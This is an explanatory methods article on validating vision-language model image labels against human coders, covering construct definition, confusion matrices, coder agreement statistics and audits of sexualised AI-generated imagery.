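# Validating vision-language model labels for image coding and for audits of harmful imagery

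## Coding images by hand and by model

Content analysis turns communication, such as news photographs, advertisements or social media posts, into data that researchers can count. People called coders put each item into a category, following written rules. Krippendorff's definition in *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) requires that the method be replicable and that the inferences from the material to its context be valid. He traced the practice back at least 75 years, to journalists' arguments about the quality of the mass media.

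For most of that history the coders were human. In the past few years researchers have also used vision-language models (VLMs), AI systems that take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. VLMs now also label images for auditors, meaning outside bodies such as research groups, newsrooms, campaigns and regulators that measure what a platform or AI system does. Whether these labels are reliable became a pressing question in January 2026, when auditors published counts of the sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced.

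### Coding by hand

Hatton and Trautner's (2011) study of magazine covers, *Equal Opportunity Objectification?*, illustrates the parts of the method. It examined whether popular media had come to sexualise women and men more often, or more intensely, over four decades. The sample was all 1,046 *Rolling Stone* covers from November 1967 to the end of 2009. They dropped 115 covers, including those with no people and those with a crowd in which no single figure stood out. They coded the central figure on group covers, and the central man and central woman separately on covers with both sexes. This gave 1,006 images, 726 of men and 280 of women.

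Two people can easily apply the word "sexualised" differently. A codebook, the written definitions and rules by which coders assign labels, is meant to prevent that. Hatton and Trautner split the concept into 11 observable features, including clothing, pose, touch and the wording of the cover line, and gave each a points scale. Clothing ran from 0 for unrevealing dress to 5 for nudity, and the highest possible total was 23. After they finished coding, the scores fell into three clusters, which they named nonsexualised (0 to 4 points), sexualised (5 to 9) and hypersexualised (10 or more).

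Hatton and Trautner first coded three randomly chosen years together to settle the rules. Trautner then coded the rest and took doubtful cases to Hatton. They compared their classifications on a random tenth of the covers and found near-perfect agreement after correcting for matches expected by chance. They then counted the results. In the 2000s, 57 of 69 images of women (83%) were sexualised to some degree, against 28 of 164 images of men (17%).

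One weakness is that the two coders had written the rules themselves, so their agreement is little evidence that strangers could apply them. Araujo, Lock and van de Velde (2020), in *Automated Visual Content Analysis (AVCA) in Communication Research*, used a stricter procedure. They wanted to sort pictures from corporate websites by whether they showed people, planet or profit, the three sides of corporate sustainability. Two students who had not helped write the codebook tested it on 296 images, and the team revised it. The team then used the coders' agreement on another 100 images to judge how usable each category was, and found "profit" borderline.

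### Earlier automated tools

Hand coding is slow. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (Prasse, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reviews hand-coded studies of climate imagery that range from 350 to 1,869 images, while users of X share more than 500,000 climate images a year. The first commercial vision services were fast, but their generic tags limited their usefulness. For a picture of two women drinking coffee in front of a window with office towers behind it, Araujo and colleagues received the tags "coffee", "daylight", "photograph", "red", "window" and "woman", none of which is a concept in communication research. Researchers could instead train a classifier for one concept on images that people had already labelled, but each new concept required new annotation. *Automated Visual Analysis for the Study of Social Media Effects* (Peng, Lock and Salah, 2023) cites a protest classifier that took about 40,000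 annotated images.

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, removed the training step. It converts an image and a list of candidate captions into numbers and picks the caption most likely to belong with the image, so the category names serve as the classifier. It does poorly when the right answer is "none of these". A CLIP-type model that Prasse and colleagues tested recognised only 9% of the climate posts whose image showed no consequence of climate change. Peng and colleagues noted that researchers could describe a concept to GPT-4 in their own words and have the model apply the description. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) set out to check GPT-4 Vision against trained researchers' labels for gender and emotion on 87 single-face images.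 They also named the problem of "rejection bias", in which the model may decline to label certain inputs, a problem no tagging service had posed in quite this form.

### What a vision-language model does with a codebook entry

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a VLM in general terms as a function that takes visual and textual input and returns an output, often text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out a common design with three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A small connecting network translates each list into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the translated patches as if they were words, together with the words of the question. From there it works like any other language model and, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains,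 predicts only text, one piece after another. The label it gives an image is therefore a likely continuation of the image and the instruction.

The prompt has to include the codebook. Prasse and colleagues' simplest prompt contained a short task description and a list of categories with the answer to give for each. Longer versions added explanations and examples. The short prompt worked best for sorting images by type (photo, meme, infographic and so on), while the explanations improved results for the other four sets of categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which deals with text rather than images, explains the purpose of two of the usual components. The definition is there so that the model applies the researcher's concept rather than the everyday sense of the word. The label wording fixes which answers are allowed, so that they can be counted afterwards.

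This is less instruction than a human coder gets. Trautner had coded three years of covers with Hatton before working alone, and could ask about an odd case. A model prompted in this way has only the entry and the image, and it normally returns a label whether or not the entry covers the case. A correct label does not prove that the image mattered, because the wording of the question can make one answer likely by itself. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* includes a control in which the same model answers the same questions without the images. The images' contribution is the gain in accuracy when they are included.

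In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) found that several leading language models could code 50,000 short text posts for a few dollars, and concluded that the bottleneck had moved from labour towards validation, reporting and governance.

### A confusion matrix for 1,000 images

Validation starts with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's labels with human ones. In an invented example, human coders decide whether each of 1,000 images shows a sexualised person. Their decisions are the reference labels, which count as correct for the test. A VLM then labels the same images.

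| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label yes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reference label no | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly positive images that the model marks positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative images that the model marks positive, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Each of these uses a single row of the table. Precision is the share of images marked positive that are truly positive, here 90 of 135, or 67%. It uses the first column, which combines numbers from both rows, so it depends on how common the property is among the images tested.

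F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.90) / (0.67 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

F1 is calculated without the 855 images that the model correctly labeled "no", but those images account for most of its 94.5% accuracy. That accuracy is only 4.5 points higher than the 90% a program would reach by answering "no" every time.

Prevalence is the share of images that have the property, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Apparent prevalence is the share that the model marks positive, 135 of 1,000, or 13.5%. The two are linked:

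apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

which gives 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135. The excess of 35 images is what remains when the 10 that the model missed are set against the 45 that it wrongly added. Had it wrongly added only 10, the apparent prevalence would have been exactly right, with 20 images still mislabelled.

### Researchers and auditors

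A researcher can often accept those 20 mislabelled images. Prasse and colleagues argue that most social scientists want to know about trends across a whole body of images, which requires accurate shares for each category but not a correct label for every image. In their larger set of images from X, the best model's shares for the different kinds of animal were off by only 2% of all labels, although its accuracy averaged over the categories was 76%. The approach is less reliable for the consequences of climate change, where 46% of the labels would have had to move to another category for the shares to match. The same model recognised just 31% of the images that showed no consequence, which gives a false positive rate of 69% if the question is simply whether an image shows a consequence of climate change.

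Comparisons are somewhat protected from labeling errors. If a model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate on images from two years, its errors distort both years in the same way. With the rates in the table above, a true difference between the years shrinks to 85% of its size (0.90 minus 0.05) but keeps its direction. This protection is lost when the error rates differ between the groups compared, which may have happened in the website study by Araujo and colleagues. They trained a separate classifier for each of three categories and ran all three on 21,841 images. The classifiers labeled 56% of the images as profit and 37% as people, and the study concluded that the business case dominates how companies picture sustainability. In the 781 training images, however, human coders had marked people more often than profit (59% versus 55%). Sampling may explain part of the gap, since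 the hand-coded images were spread fairly evenly over the companies, while the full set gives more weight to companies with large websites. Classifiers that missed images in the people category would also produce such a gap.

An auditor usually has neither kind of protection. Audits typically report the number or share of harmful images on a named company's service, rather than a comparison. At the error rates in the table, a model would count 135,000 sexualised images in a set of a million that contains 100,000. A third of the images it counted would not be sexualised, and a company that holds the full set could find them. If the model instead misses harmful images, the company can quote the low count in its defence. Harmful images are also often rare, so the model has far more harmless images to mislabel than harmful ones to find.

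A company can dispute such a number at any of the five steps that produced it. The auditor first defines what counts as a positive image, which determines each image's row in the table. The auditor then collects the images, which determines what goes into the table and what larger population those images can represent. Next, people label a sample by hand, and their mistakes carry into every later figure. The auditor compares the model's labels with theirs to fill in the four inner cells. Finally, the auditor estimates the true rate for images that no human coder has looked at, working back from the model's 13.5% to the true 10%.

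## Defining what is to be counted

An auditor who reports that 13% of a platform's images are sexualised has already decided what "sexualised" covers, and an accuracy test cannot show whether that definition is a good one. If the human coders and the model use the same poor definition, they can agree on every image and the figure will still be misleading.

Sexualisation is a construct, an abstract property that researchers cannot measure directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this by contrasting height with socioeconomic status. A ruler measures a person's height with small errors, but researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from indicators such as income, education and occupation, and every way of combining these rests on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which a label measures the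 concept the conclusion is about. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree and that researchers have to argue for it.

### From concept to prompt

The usual account of how a concept becomes a measurement comes from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. *Measurement Validity* (2001) distinguishes four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word. For "sexualised image" that might include nudity, pose, the photographer's intention, the effect on viewers and the humiliation of the person shown. The researcher selects from these meanings and writes an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. The third level is the instruments, such as codebook rules and scoring scales, and the fourth is the scores for individual images. In Hatton and Trautner's magazine study, the instrument was the points scale and the scores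 were the totals for each image.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, then list the language patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and plan to add up the occurrences. They decide who or what will do the counting only after these steps. Keeping the stages apart separates disputes about whether animal comparisons are what "demeaning" should mean from disputes about whether the annotators found all the comparisons. People with no technical training, including members of the groups concerned, can take part in the first kind of dispute. A company that contests an audit may raise either kind, but using a more accurate model addresses only the second.

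AI evaluations often do not define what they measure. Wallach and colleagues point to two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models that described stereotypes only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation counts as one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence for construct validity.

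Using a VLM also requires turning the codebook into a prompt. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, begin their procedure for coding political texts by preparing a codebook that both people and models can use. They then test whether the model can handle it at all before measuring accuracy. The wording of the prompt can change what the model measures. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, describes a study of moral language in which a model initially marked appeals to authority 96% more often than human coders did. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it marked them 38% less often on the same texts. Labels for care, a more concrete moral category, stayed stable. There is less evidence of this kind for images, and Prasse and colleagues note that social scientists have little systematic guidance on writing prompts.

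Pita's remedy is to split the construct into components, have the model answer each one separately and give its evidence, and combine the answers by a published rule. For an image, the prompt might ask about clothing, pose and sexual contact, and a few lines of code would then apply the threshold. If the prompt contains only the word "sexualised", nobody can tell which definition produced the count. Splitting the question makes errors easier to trace, but the model may still base its answer about pose on something other than pose.

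### Visible, inferred and absent from the image

Content analysts call a category manifest if it is plainly visible, such as a swimsuit or a flag, and latent if the coder has to infer it. The distinction affects people as well as software. *(Re)Establishing quality criteria for content analysis* (Haim, Hase and colleagues, 2023) summarises a comparison of student coders and crowdworkers whose labels were valid enough for the more manifest categories but not for the more latent ones.

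Sexualisation and glorification are both latent. An extremist group's flag may be equally visible on a recruitment poster and in a news photograph of a police raid, but only the poster glorifies the group. Peng and colleagues describe this as the gap between what computer vision tools return and what communication researchers study: a tool can recognise a gun, but what the gun means depends on who is holding it and where. VLMs narrow the gap, but their labels are still inferences, and reasonable people may disagree about them.

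Other properties, such as whether the subject consented and what the original photograph showed, cannot be determined from the image alone. The same file could be a portrait that a woman commissioned or a stranger's edit of her holiday photograph, and no model could tell which from the pixels. Identity usually cannot be determined from the image either, since a coder who recognises a celebrity is using outside knowledge. For age, a coder can only judge how old somebody looks, and a wholly generated person has no true age, so "appears to be under 18" and "is under 18" need separate definitions.

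Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, offer a test for such cases, representation sufficiency, which requires the input to retain the information that the definition depends on. A video transcript, for example, fails the test for music. Researchers can apply the test by reading the codebook before they run any model. An image alone fails the test for consent. If an auditor adds the text of the post, the request that produced the image or the photograph it was made from, a coder can establish whether the user altered a photograph that somebody else had posted. Finding out whether the person who posted it agreed may still require a statement from them. A model may also fail to use the information it is given. Two of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested could transcribe speech from the audio track but rarely detected music on it.

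Adding rules to the codebook helps when the instructions are unclear, but not when the data lack the information needed to answer. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call the first problem ambiguity and the second impossibility. They recommend a "cannot be annotated" option so that a team can see which problem it has. The option is especially useful with a model, because researchers often restrict its output to the permitted codes, as Pipal and colleagues did. A model that may answer only "consensual" or "non-consensual" will return one of the two for every image, so the data will look complete even if some images do not show whether there was consent.

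### Four constructs that are easy to confuse

Public arguments about AI-edited images tend to confuse four constructs. "Minimal attire" means that the person shown wears swimwear, underwear or less. "Sexualised" means that the image presents the person as an object of sexual interest, judged by the features listed in the codebook. "Non-consensual" means that the person did not agree to the original photograph, the edit or its publication, and the definition must specify which. Somebody who posted a holiday picture has not, by doing so, agreed to an altered version. "Illegal" means that the image, or some act involving it, breaks a particular law in a particular place.

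The invented cases below all involve images of real, identifiable adults. The last column concerns the US Take It Down Act, as law professor Alexandra Yelderman explains it in Molander's *Undressing the Law*. She says the act forbids publishing digitally altered nudes of identifiable people without their consent, but does not seem to cover bikini pictures or merely suggestive material.

| Invented image | Minimal attire | Sexualised | Non-consensual | Illegal under the act |
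|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model poses suggestively in underwear for an advertisement she agreed to | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A man posts an ordinary photograph of himself on a beach | Yes | No | No | No |
| A user posts an edit that puts a fully clothed colleague in a sexually degrading scene | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A user posts an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini | Yes | Depends on the codebook | Yes | Probably not |
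| A user posts an edit that makes a stranger appear nude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Suppose a VLM's labels for minimal attire match those of human coders on every image. An auditor runs it on two hypothetical collections of 100 images and finds minimal attire in 60 of each. The first collection comes from swimwear brands and people's own holiday albums, and contains no non-consensual images. The second comes from a forum where users alter photographs of other people. Of its 60 minimally dressed images, 55 are non-consensual edits, as are 10 of its 40 clothed ones. The measured rate of minimal attire is 60% in both collections, but the share of non-consensual images is 0% in the first and 65% in the second.

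In the second collection, the forum, the attire label looks like a good detector of non-consensual images, with a sensitivity of 55 out of 65 (85%) and a precision of 55 out of 60 (92%). In the first, the albums, its precision is zero. The connection between bare skin and missing consent is specific to the forum, so validating the label there would not show an auditor how well it detects non-consensual images in the albums.

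A count of sexualised images that appear to show minors is not a count of illegal images, even if every label is right. Yelderman says that any pornographic depiction of an actual, identifiable minor is illegal in the United States, whether real or altered, and even if nobody publishes it. Yet depictions of minors in bikinis, which Grok allegedly produced, might not count as child pornography under current case law. Realistic images that depict no actual person fall under obscenity law, which protects work of serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An auditor may still have excellent reasons to publish a count of sexualised images, since an image can do harm without meeting a statutory definition. But if the auditor calls them illegal, the company can easily rebut the claim. Laws also differ between countries, so a label that means "illegal" has to name the law.

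### Checking a label against its definition

Getting the same result repeatedly is little evidence that a measurement is valid. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) used a language model to score the same documents five times on, among other things, concern about safety. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation measure above 0.99 on each scale. This agreement did not establish what the scores measured, because an author can mention AI safety often without being worried about it. Measurement theory has several checks on what a score means, and four of them apply directly to image labels.

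Content validity concerns whether the rules cover everything in the definition and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. A rule that equates sexualisation with minimal attire fails in the same two ways, since it misses the degrading edit of a clothed colleague and includes the man on the beach. The rule for adding up the parts also needs checking. On Hatton and Trautner's scale, nudity alone earns enough points to put an image in the sexualised range, without any sexual pose or touch. That may suit *Rolling Stone* covers, but it would be a poor rule for a collection that includes medical photographs or classical paintings.

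This check requires people who know the concept, and sometimes only those affected will notice an omission. Wallach and colleagues mention a list of demeaning phrases that left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Similarly, an image codebook built around swimwear and underwear could overlook an edit that removes a woman's headscarf, because she would still count as fully clothed even though she may feel undressed.

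To test convergent validity, the researcher compares the label with an already validated measure of the same concept. Trained coders could score a few hundred images on a detailed scale like Hatton and Trautner's, and the images the model labels "sexualised" should mostly be those with high totals. However, the two measures may agree only because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools that also rely on arrests. Similarly, a commercial nudity filter and a VLM may agree because both respond to bare skin.

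Discriminant validity requires that a label not follow a different concept more closely than the two concepts are really related. We would expect some correlation between sexualisation and skin exposure, but a near-perfect one would suggest that the model is measuring skin. The most informative images show one without the other, such as competitive swimmers and clothed figures in degrading scenes. Pita describes a similar experiment with text, in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the models on pairs where the usual shortcut of looking for shared words gives the wrong answer. Accuracy fell below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%. An ordinary random sample would have contained few such pairs, so the models would have appeared accurate. An auditor can build a similar set of images with little effort, and should also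 check whether the label varies with the gender, body size or skin colour of the person shown when pose and clothing are alike.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a label predicts something outside the codebook that should go with it. If a label captures harmful sexualisation, images with it should attract more complaints from the people depicted, or more removal requests, than images without it. The platform usually holds those records, so an outside auditor may have to work with court filings or a survey of victims. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because the definition may be wrong, the model may be applying it badly, or the people depicted may never have learned that the image exists.

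None of the four is a pass mark. Wallach and colleagues say the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, and an accusation against a named company carries high stakes.

### The unit and the denominator

Prevalence is a share of something, so the definition is incomplete until the auditor has said of what. Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of population as part of what a measurement means. The outputs of a chatbot in typical use and its outputs when people are trying to provoke it are different populations, and each suits a different purpose. For images on a social network there are at least three candidates. An invented month might look like this:

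| Population | Total | Sexualised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Images posted | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Views of posted images | 50,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 8% |

All three percentages are correct. The first describes what the system produces for its users, the second what those users make public, and the third what the audience sees. A company will prefer to cite the 5% and a campaigner the 20%, and either choice is fair if the denominator is in the same sentence as the figure. Views are a good measure of the audience's exposure but a poor guide to the injury to the person depicted, who may be hurt more by one image seen by twelve colleagues than by one seen by thousands of strangers.

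The unit of counting needs the same care. One request may return four versions of a picture, users may repost a single picture hundreds of times, and a group photograph may contain one altered person among five. Hatton and Trautner counted each figure on a cover rather than each cover. An auditor could also count distinct people, because a thousand images of one woman and one image each of a thousand women give the same image count but describe very different events. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had faced the problem of choosing a unit with trial transcripts. Her team coded longer passages to raise agreement between coders, and so recorded repeated sexual references to a woman only once, although the repetition was part of what made them damaging.

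A model's test set is a bad source for estimating any of these shares. Pipal and colleagues deliberately oversampled rarer categories of news video in their test set, so 33% of it showed conflict, compared with 14% of the full collection. They therefore made no estimate for the platform.

### When a visible proxy is good enough

Auditors cannot wait for perfect information about consent, and a visible proxy is legitimate if the claim matches it. A VLM can support the claim that "in a random sample of images that the chatbot posted, 60% showed a person in underwear or swimwear", and a company can verify that claim and will find it hard to dismiss. Proxies are routine in social science. Jacobs and Wallach object to leaving the assumption behind a proxy unstated and untested. Their clearest case is the software that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest need of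 extra care. It used predicted cost as a proxy for need, but patients with less access to care cost less at the same level of need, and in one model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The prediction would have been unobjectionable if everyone had used it only as a forecast of cost.

Narrowing the claim to match the proxy may leave it too weak to support the conclusion that made the audit worth doing. Few regulators, for example, will act on a count of images showing swimwear. The auditor can partly address this by drawing a random subsample of the images labelled as minimal attire, tracing each to its source and reporting how many began as somebody else's photograph. A second subsample, from the images without the label, is just as necessary. The number of images labelled as minimal attire is not a safe minimum for the number of non-consensual images. In the two invented collections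 above, it overstated that number by 60 in the albums and understated it by 5 in the forum.

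## Human reference labels and coder agreement

The rows of a confusion matrix are reference labels assigned by human coders. If the coders overlook ten sexualised images that a model correctly flags, the matrix counts them as false positives, and if the model misses the same ten, no error appears. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the auditor shows where the reference labels came from.

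### Making the labels

Researchers usually start with a pilot, in which two or more people apply a draft codebook to a small sample, discuss the items they labeled differently, and rewrite the rules that caused the disagreements. They then freeze the codebook and train the coders on worked examples. In the next step, independent double coding, at least two coders label the same new items without consulting each other. Someone then decides the items on which the coders differ, a step called adjudication. The team cannot reuse the pilot items as test items because it has already fitted the rules to them.

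*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) documents a full cycle, using chatbot transcripts instead of images, in a study of how language models behave when a user keeps pushing them to say or do something they should not. Parikh read 40 transcripts, noted 97 kinds of behaviour and grouped them into a draft codebook. Six language models then applied the draft to every transcript, and Parikh revised it once, mainly where the labels suggested that a definition could be read two ways. The frozen version had 17 codes for the manner of a reply. Parikh also tried a further revision that raised agreement among the models, but dropped it because it did not improve their agreement with any human coder, a problem that a team relying on model output alone would have missed.

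Parikh and two student assistants with about 45 minutes of training each coded 50 other transcripts independently. Their agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. After Parikh adjudicated all three sets of labels, alpha was 0.79. Parikh points out that the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. The adjudicated labels may well be the better reference, but the coefficient to publish is the one from before adjudication.

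Clearer rules can raise agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students reached an alpha of about 0.27 when they marked whether texts dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They reached 0.64 after adding sharper definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. They were relabelling the same texts, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

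A company that disputes an audit will ask who the coders were. If a campaign's own staff labeled the images, the company can easily object that they found what they were looking for. It helps to recruit coders with no stake in the result, freeze the codebook before anybody sees a count, and keep each coder's original labels so that others can recompute the agreement. These steps are possible only when coders may lawfully view the images, which excludes some of the worst material.

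### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two coders label alike. Its flaw is that two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree, whether or not they looked at the pictures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no".

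Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the coders' labels were shuffled among the items. Kappa in its basic form works for two coders and unordered categories. Alpha works for any number of coders, allows missing labels and can treat categories as an ordered scale. For these reasons, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed alpha as the standard in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.

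Suppose two coders label 1,000 images. Each marks 10 as sexualised, and they have 5 of these in common.

| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A says no | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 images, or 99%. Chance would produce nearly as much agreement:

p_e = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802

κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.495

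For alpha, the coders disagree on 10 of 1,000 images, so D_o is 0.01. Together they have given 2,000 labels, of which 20 are "yes" and 1,980 "no". Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability

D_e = 2 × 20 × 1,980 / (2,000 × 1,999) ≈ 0.01981

α = 1 − 0.01 / 0.01981 ≈ 0.495

Both coefficients are about 0.50, which means that the coders achieved half of the agreement available beyond chance. Agreement was similarly limited on the positives alone, where the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 images that at least one of them marked. This is still far better than guessing, since two people who each picked 10 images at random would agree on an average of 0.1 images.

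Real data show the same pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, PhD students coded texts for 14 categories. They agreed on 90% of texts about commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37, and on 88% of texts about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. The paper attributes low alphas like the first partly to rarity, since fewer than 14% of the labels for commercial issues were positive. An auditor's claim rests on the rare positives, so a coefficient that ignores the easy negatives is more relevant than percent agreement, even if coders score lower on it simply because a category is rare.

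The customary thresholds come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, which advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff ties the choice of standard to the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and neither number follows from a theorem. In *Reliability in Content Analysis*, he also complains of widespread misconceptions about how such coefficients behave. Haim and colleagues list what counts as a sufficient threshold among the field's current debates. Only one of the 14 political science categories reached 0.80, and two more reached 0.667, though these coders were untrained.

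Another objection is that a threshold encourages mechanical coding rules. Counting any bare midriff as sexualised, for example, could push alpha close to 1 without measuring sexualisation. An auditor should report alpha for each category, and it is reasonable to expect at least 0.80 for labels that support an accusation.

### Reliability samples for rare categories

In the example above, a single image can change kappa a lot, even after the work of coding a thousand images. If the coders had shared 6 positives instead of 5, kappa would have risen from about 0.50 to 0.60, and with 8 it would have been 0.80.

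*Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in the manual for the research coding program ATLAS.ti, gives the rule of thumb that a sample should be big enough to yield at least five chance agreements for each code. If two coders each mark 1% of images as positive, the expected number of chance agreements on positives is the sample size times 0.01 × 0.01, so five would require 50,000 double-coded images. If each coder marked 25%, 80 images would be enough.

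The practical solution is to enrich the reliability sample with likely positives, which can come from user reports, caption searches and images that a model has flagged. Relying on the model alone would leave out the kinds of image it misses. Coders should not know how an image was found, since knowing that users reported it, for example, would be a strong hint that it is positive.

Enriching a sample with positive images can raise kappa even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two coders each recognise 90% of the truly positive images and wrongly mark 5% of the others, and their errors are independent. In a sample that is half positive, their kappa is 0.72. In a sample that is 1% positive, it is 0.13, because most of their positive marks are false alarms, which rarely coincide. An auditor who reports the 0.72 must also report the share of positive images in the sample. The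 same coders should also label a random sample of ordinary images, because that is the only way to find out how often they raise false alarms in the material being audited.

### Humans with humans, models with humans, models with models

Reports on automated coding often quote "agreement" without specifying who agreed with whom. Agreement between independent human coders is evidence that the labels came from the codebook rather than one person's taste. It doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because coders who trained together may share a misreading.

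Agreement between a model and human coders measures how well the model reproduces those coders' labels, and the auditor calculates error rates from this comparison. When the labels differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the item may allow both readings, and the agreement coefficient doesn't show which.

Agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, shows only consistency. Parikh's six models agreed with each other at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the three humans. The models may have been more accurate than the humans, or they may have made the same errors as each other, since commercial models are trained on much the same material. Disagreement between models is more useful because it points to items that people will probably find hard too.

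*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes all three comparisons on the same items. It argues that patterns of agreement do not distinguish recent language models from attentive human coders. The study took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies and used 100 texts per concept. Thirteen language models and three PhD students, who also wrote the paper, applied identical codebooks. The students did not train together or discuss cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked. In addition, 165 crowd workers coded smaller sets.

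In the seven studies where humans agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and agreement between humans and models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all models except the oldest. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with humans ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the three students less than the models did.

The models and the students also tended to disagree on the same texts. In the more reliable studies, the models matched one student's label on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, and on 66% when those two disagreed. Disagreement among the models also rose, from 0.075 to 0.250 on an index that runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. Much of what looks like model error may therefore come from ambiguous items or coding rules.

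Two limitations call for caution before applying these findings to images of people. Untrained coders are a low standard for comparison, and according to the paper, a trained team would probably agree more. The students also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, although a check with three original codebooks gave the same main findings.

The bigger difficulty for an auditor is that a model can agree with human coders as well as they agree with each other and still produce a different count. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 images as sexualised and share 15, which gives a kappa of 0.69. A model marks all 25 images that either coder marked, plus 5 more. Its kappa with each coder is 0.74, higher than the coders' kappa with each other, but its count of 30 sexualised images is 50% higher than either coder's.

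### Can the model take a coder's place?

Even careful coders sometimes disagree with the majority, so a model should not be expected to match the majority every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual coders instead. Their test needs at least three people to label the same items, and they find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

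The procedure leaves out one coder at a time and compares how well the model and that coder represent the remaining coders. Suppose Ana, Carl and the model mark an image as sexualised, and Ben does not. With Ben left out, the model matches both remaining coders and Ben matches neither, so only the model gets credit for that image. With Ana left out, Ben and Carl disagree, and the model and Ana each match one of them, so they tie and both get credit.

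Over all the images, this gives two shares for each coder: how often the model did at least as well as the coder (ρ_f), and how often the coder did at least as well as the model (ρ_h). The model beats that coder if a significance test supports

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than human coders. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders after a correction for multiple tests.

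They tried six models on ten datasets, two of which contained images. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On the skin lesion dataset, which undergraduates had scored, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students and GPT-4o beat none. All the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Because results can differ between features in this way, an auditor who has split "sexualised" into clothing, pose and touch should test each part separately.

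Calderon and colleagues explain that the standard version fails on rare categories. In one of their datasets, the majority label was the top score for 89% of items, so a model that always gave that score would pass by tying with the left-out coder on nearly every item. In an audit where each coder marks 1% of images as harmful, a program that answers "no" to every image can do worse than a left-out coder on at most 1% of them. This is well within all the suggested allowances, so the program would pass without finding any harmful images. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, which gives the few positives as much total weight as the many negatives. This still requires a sample enriched to contain enough positives.

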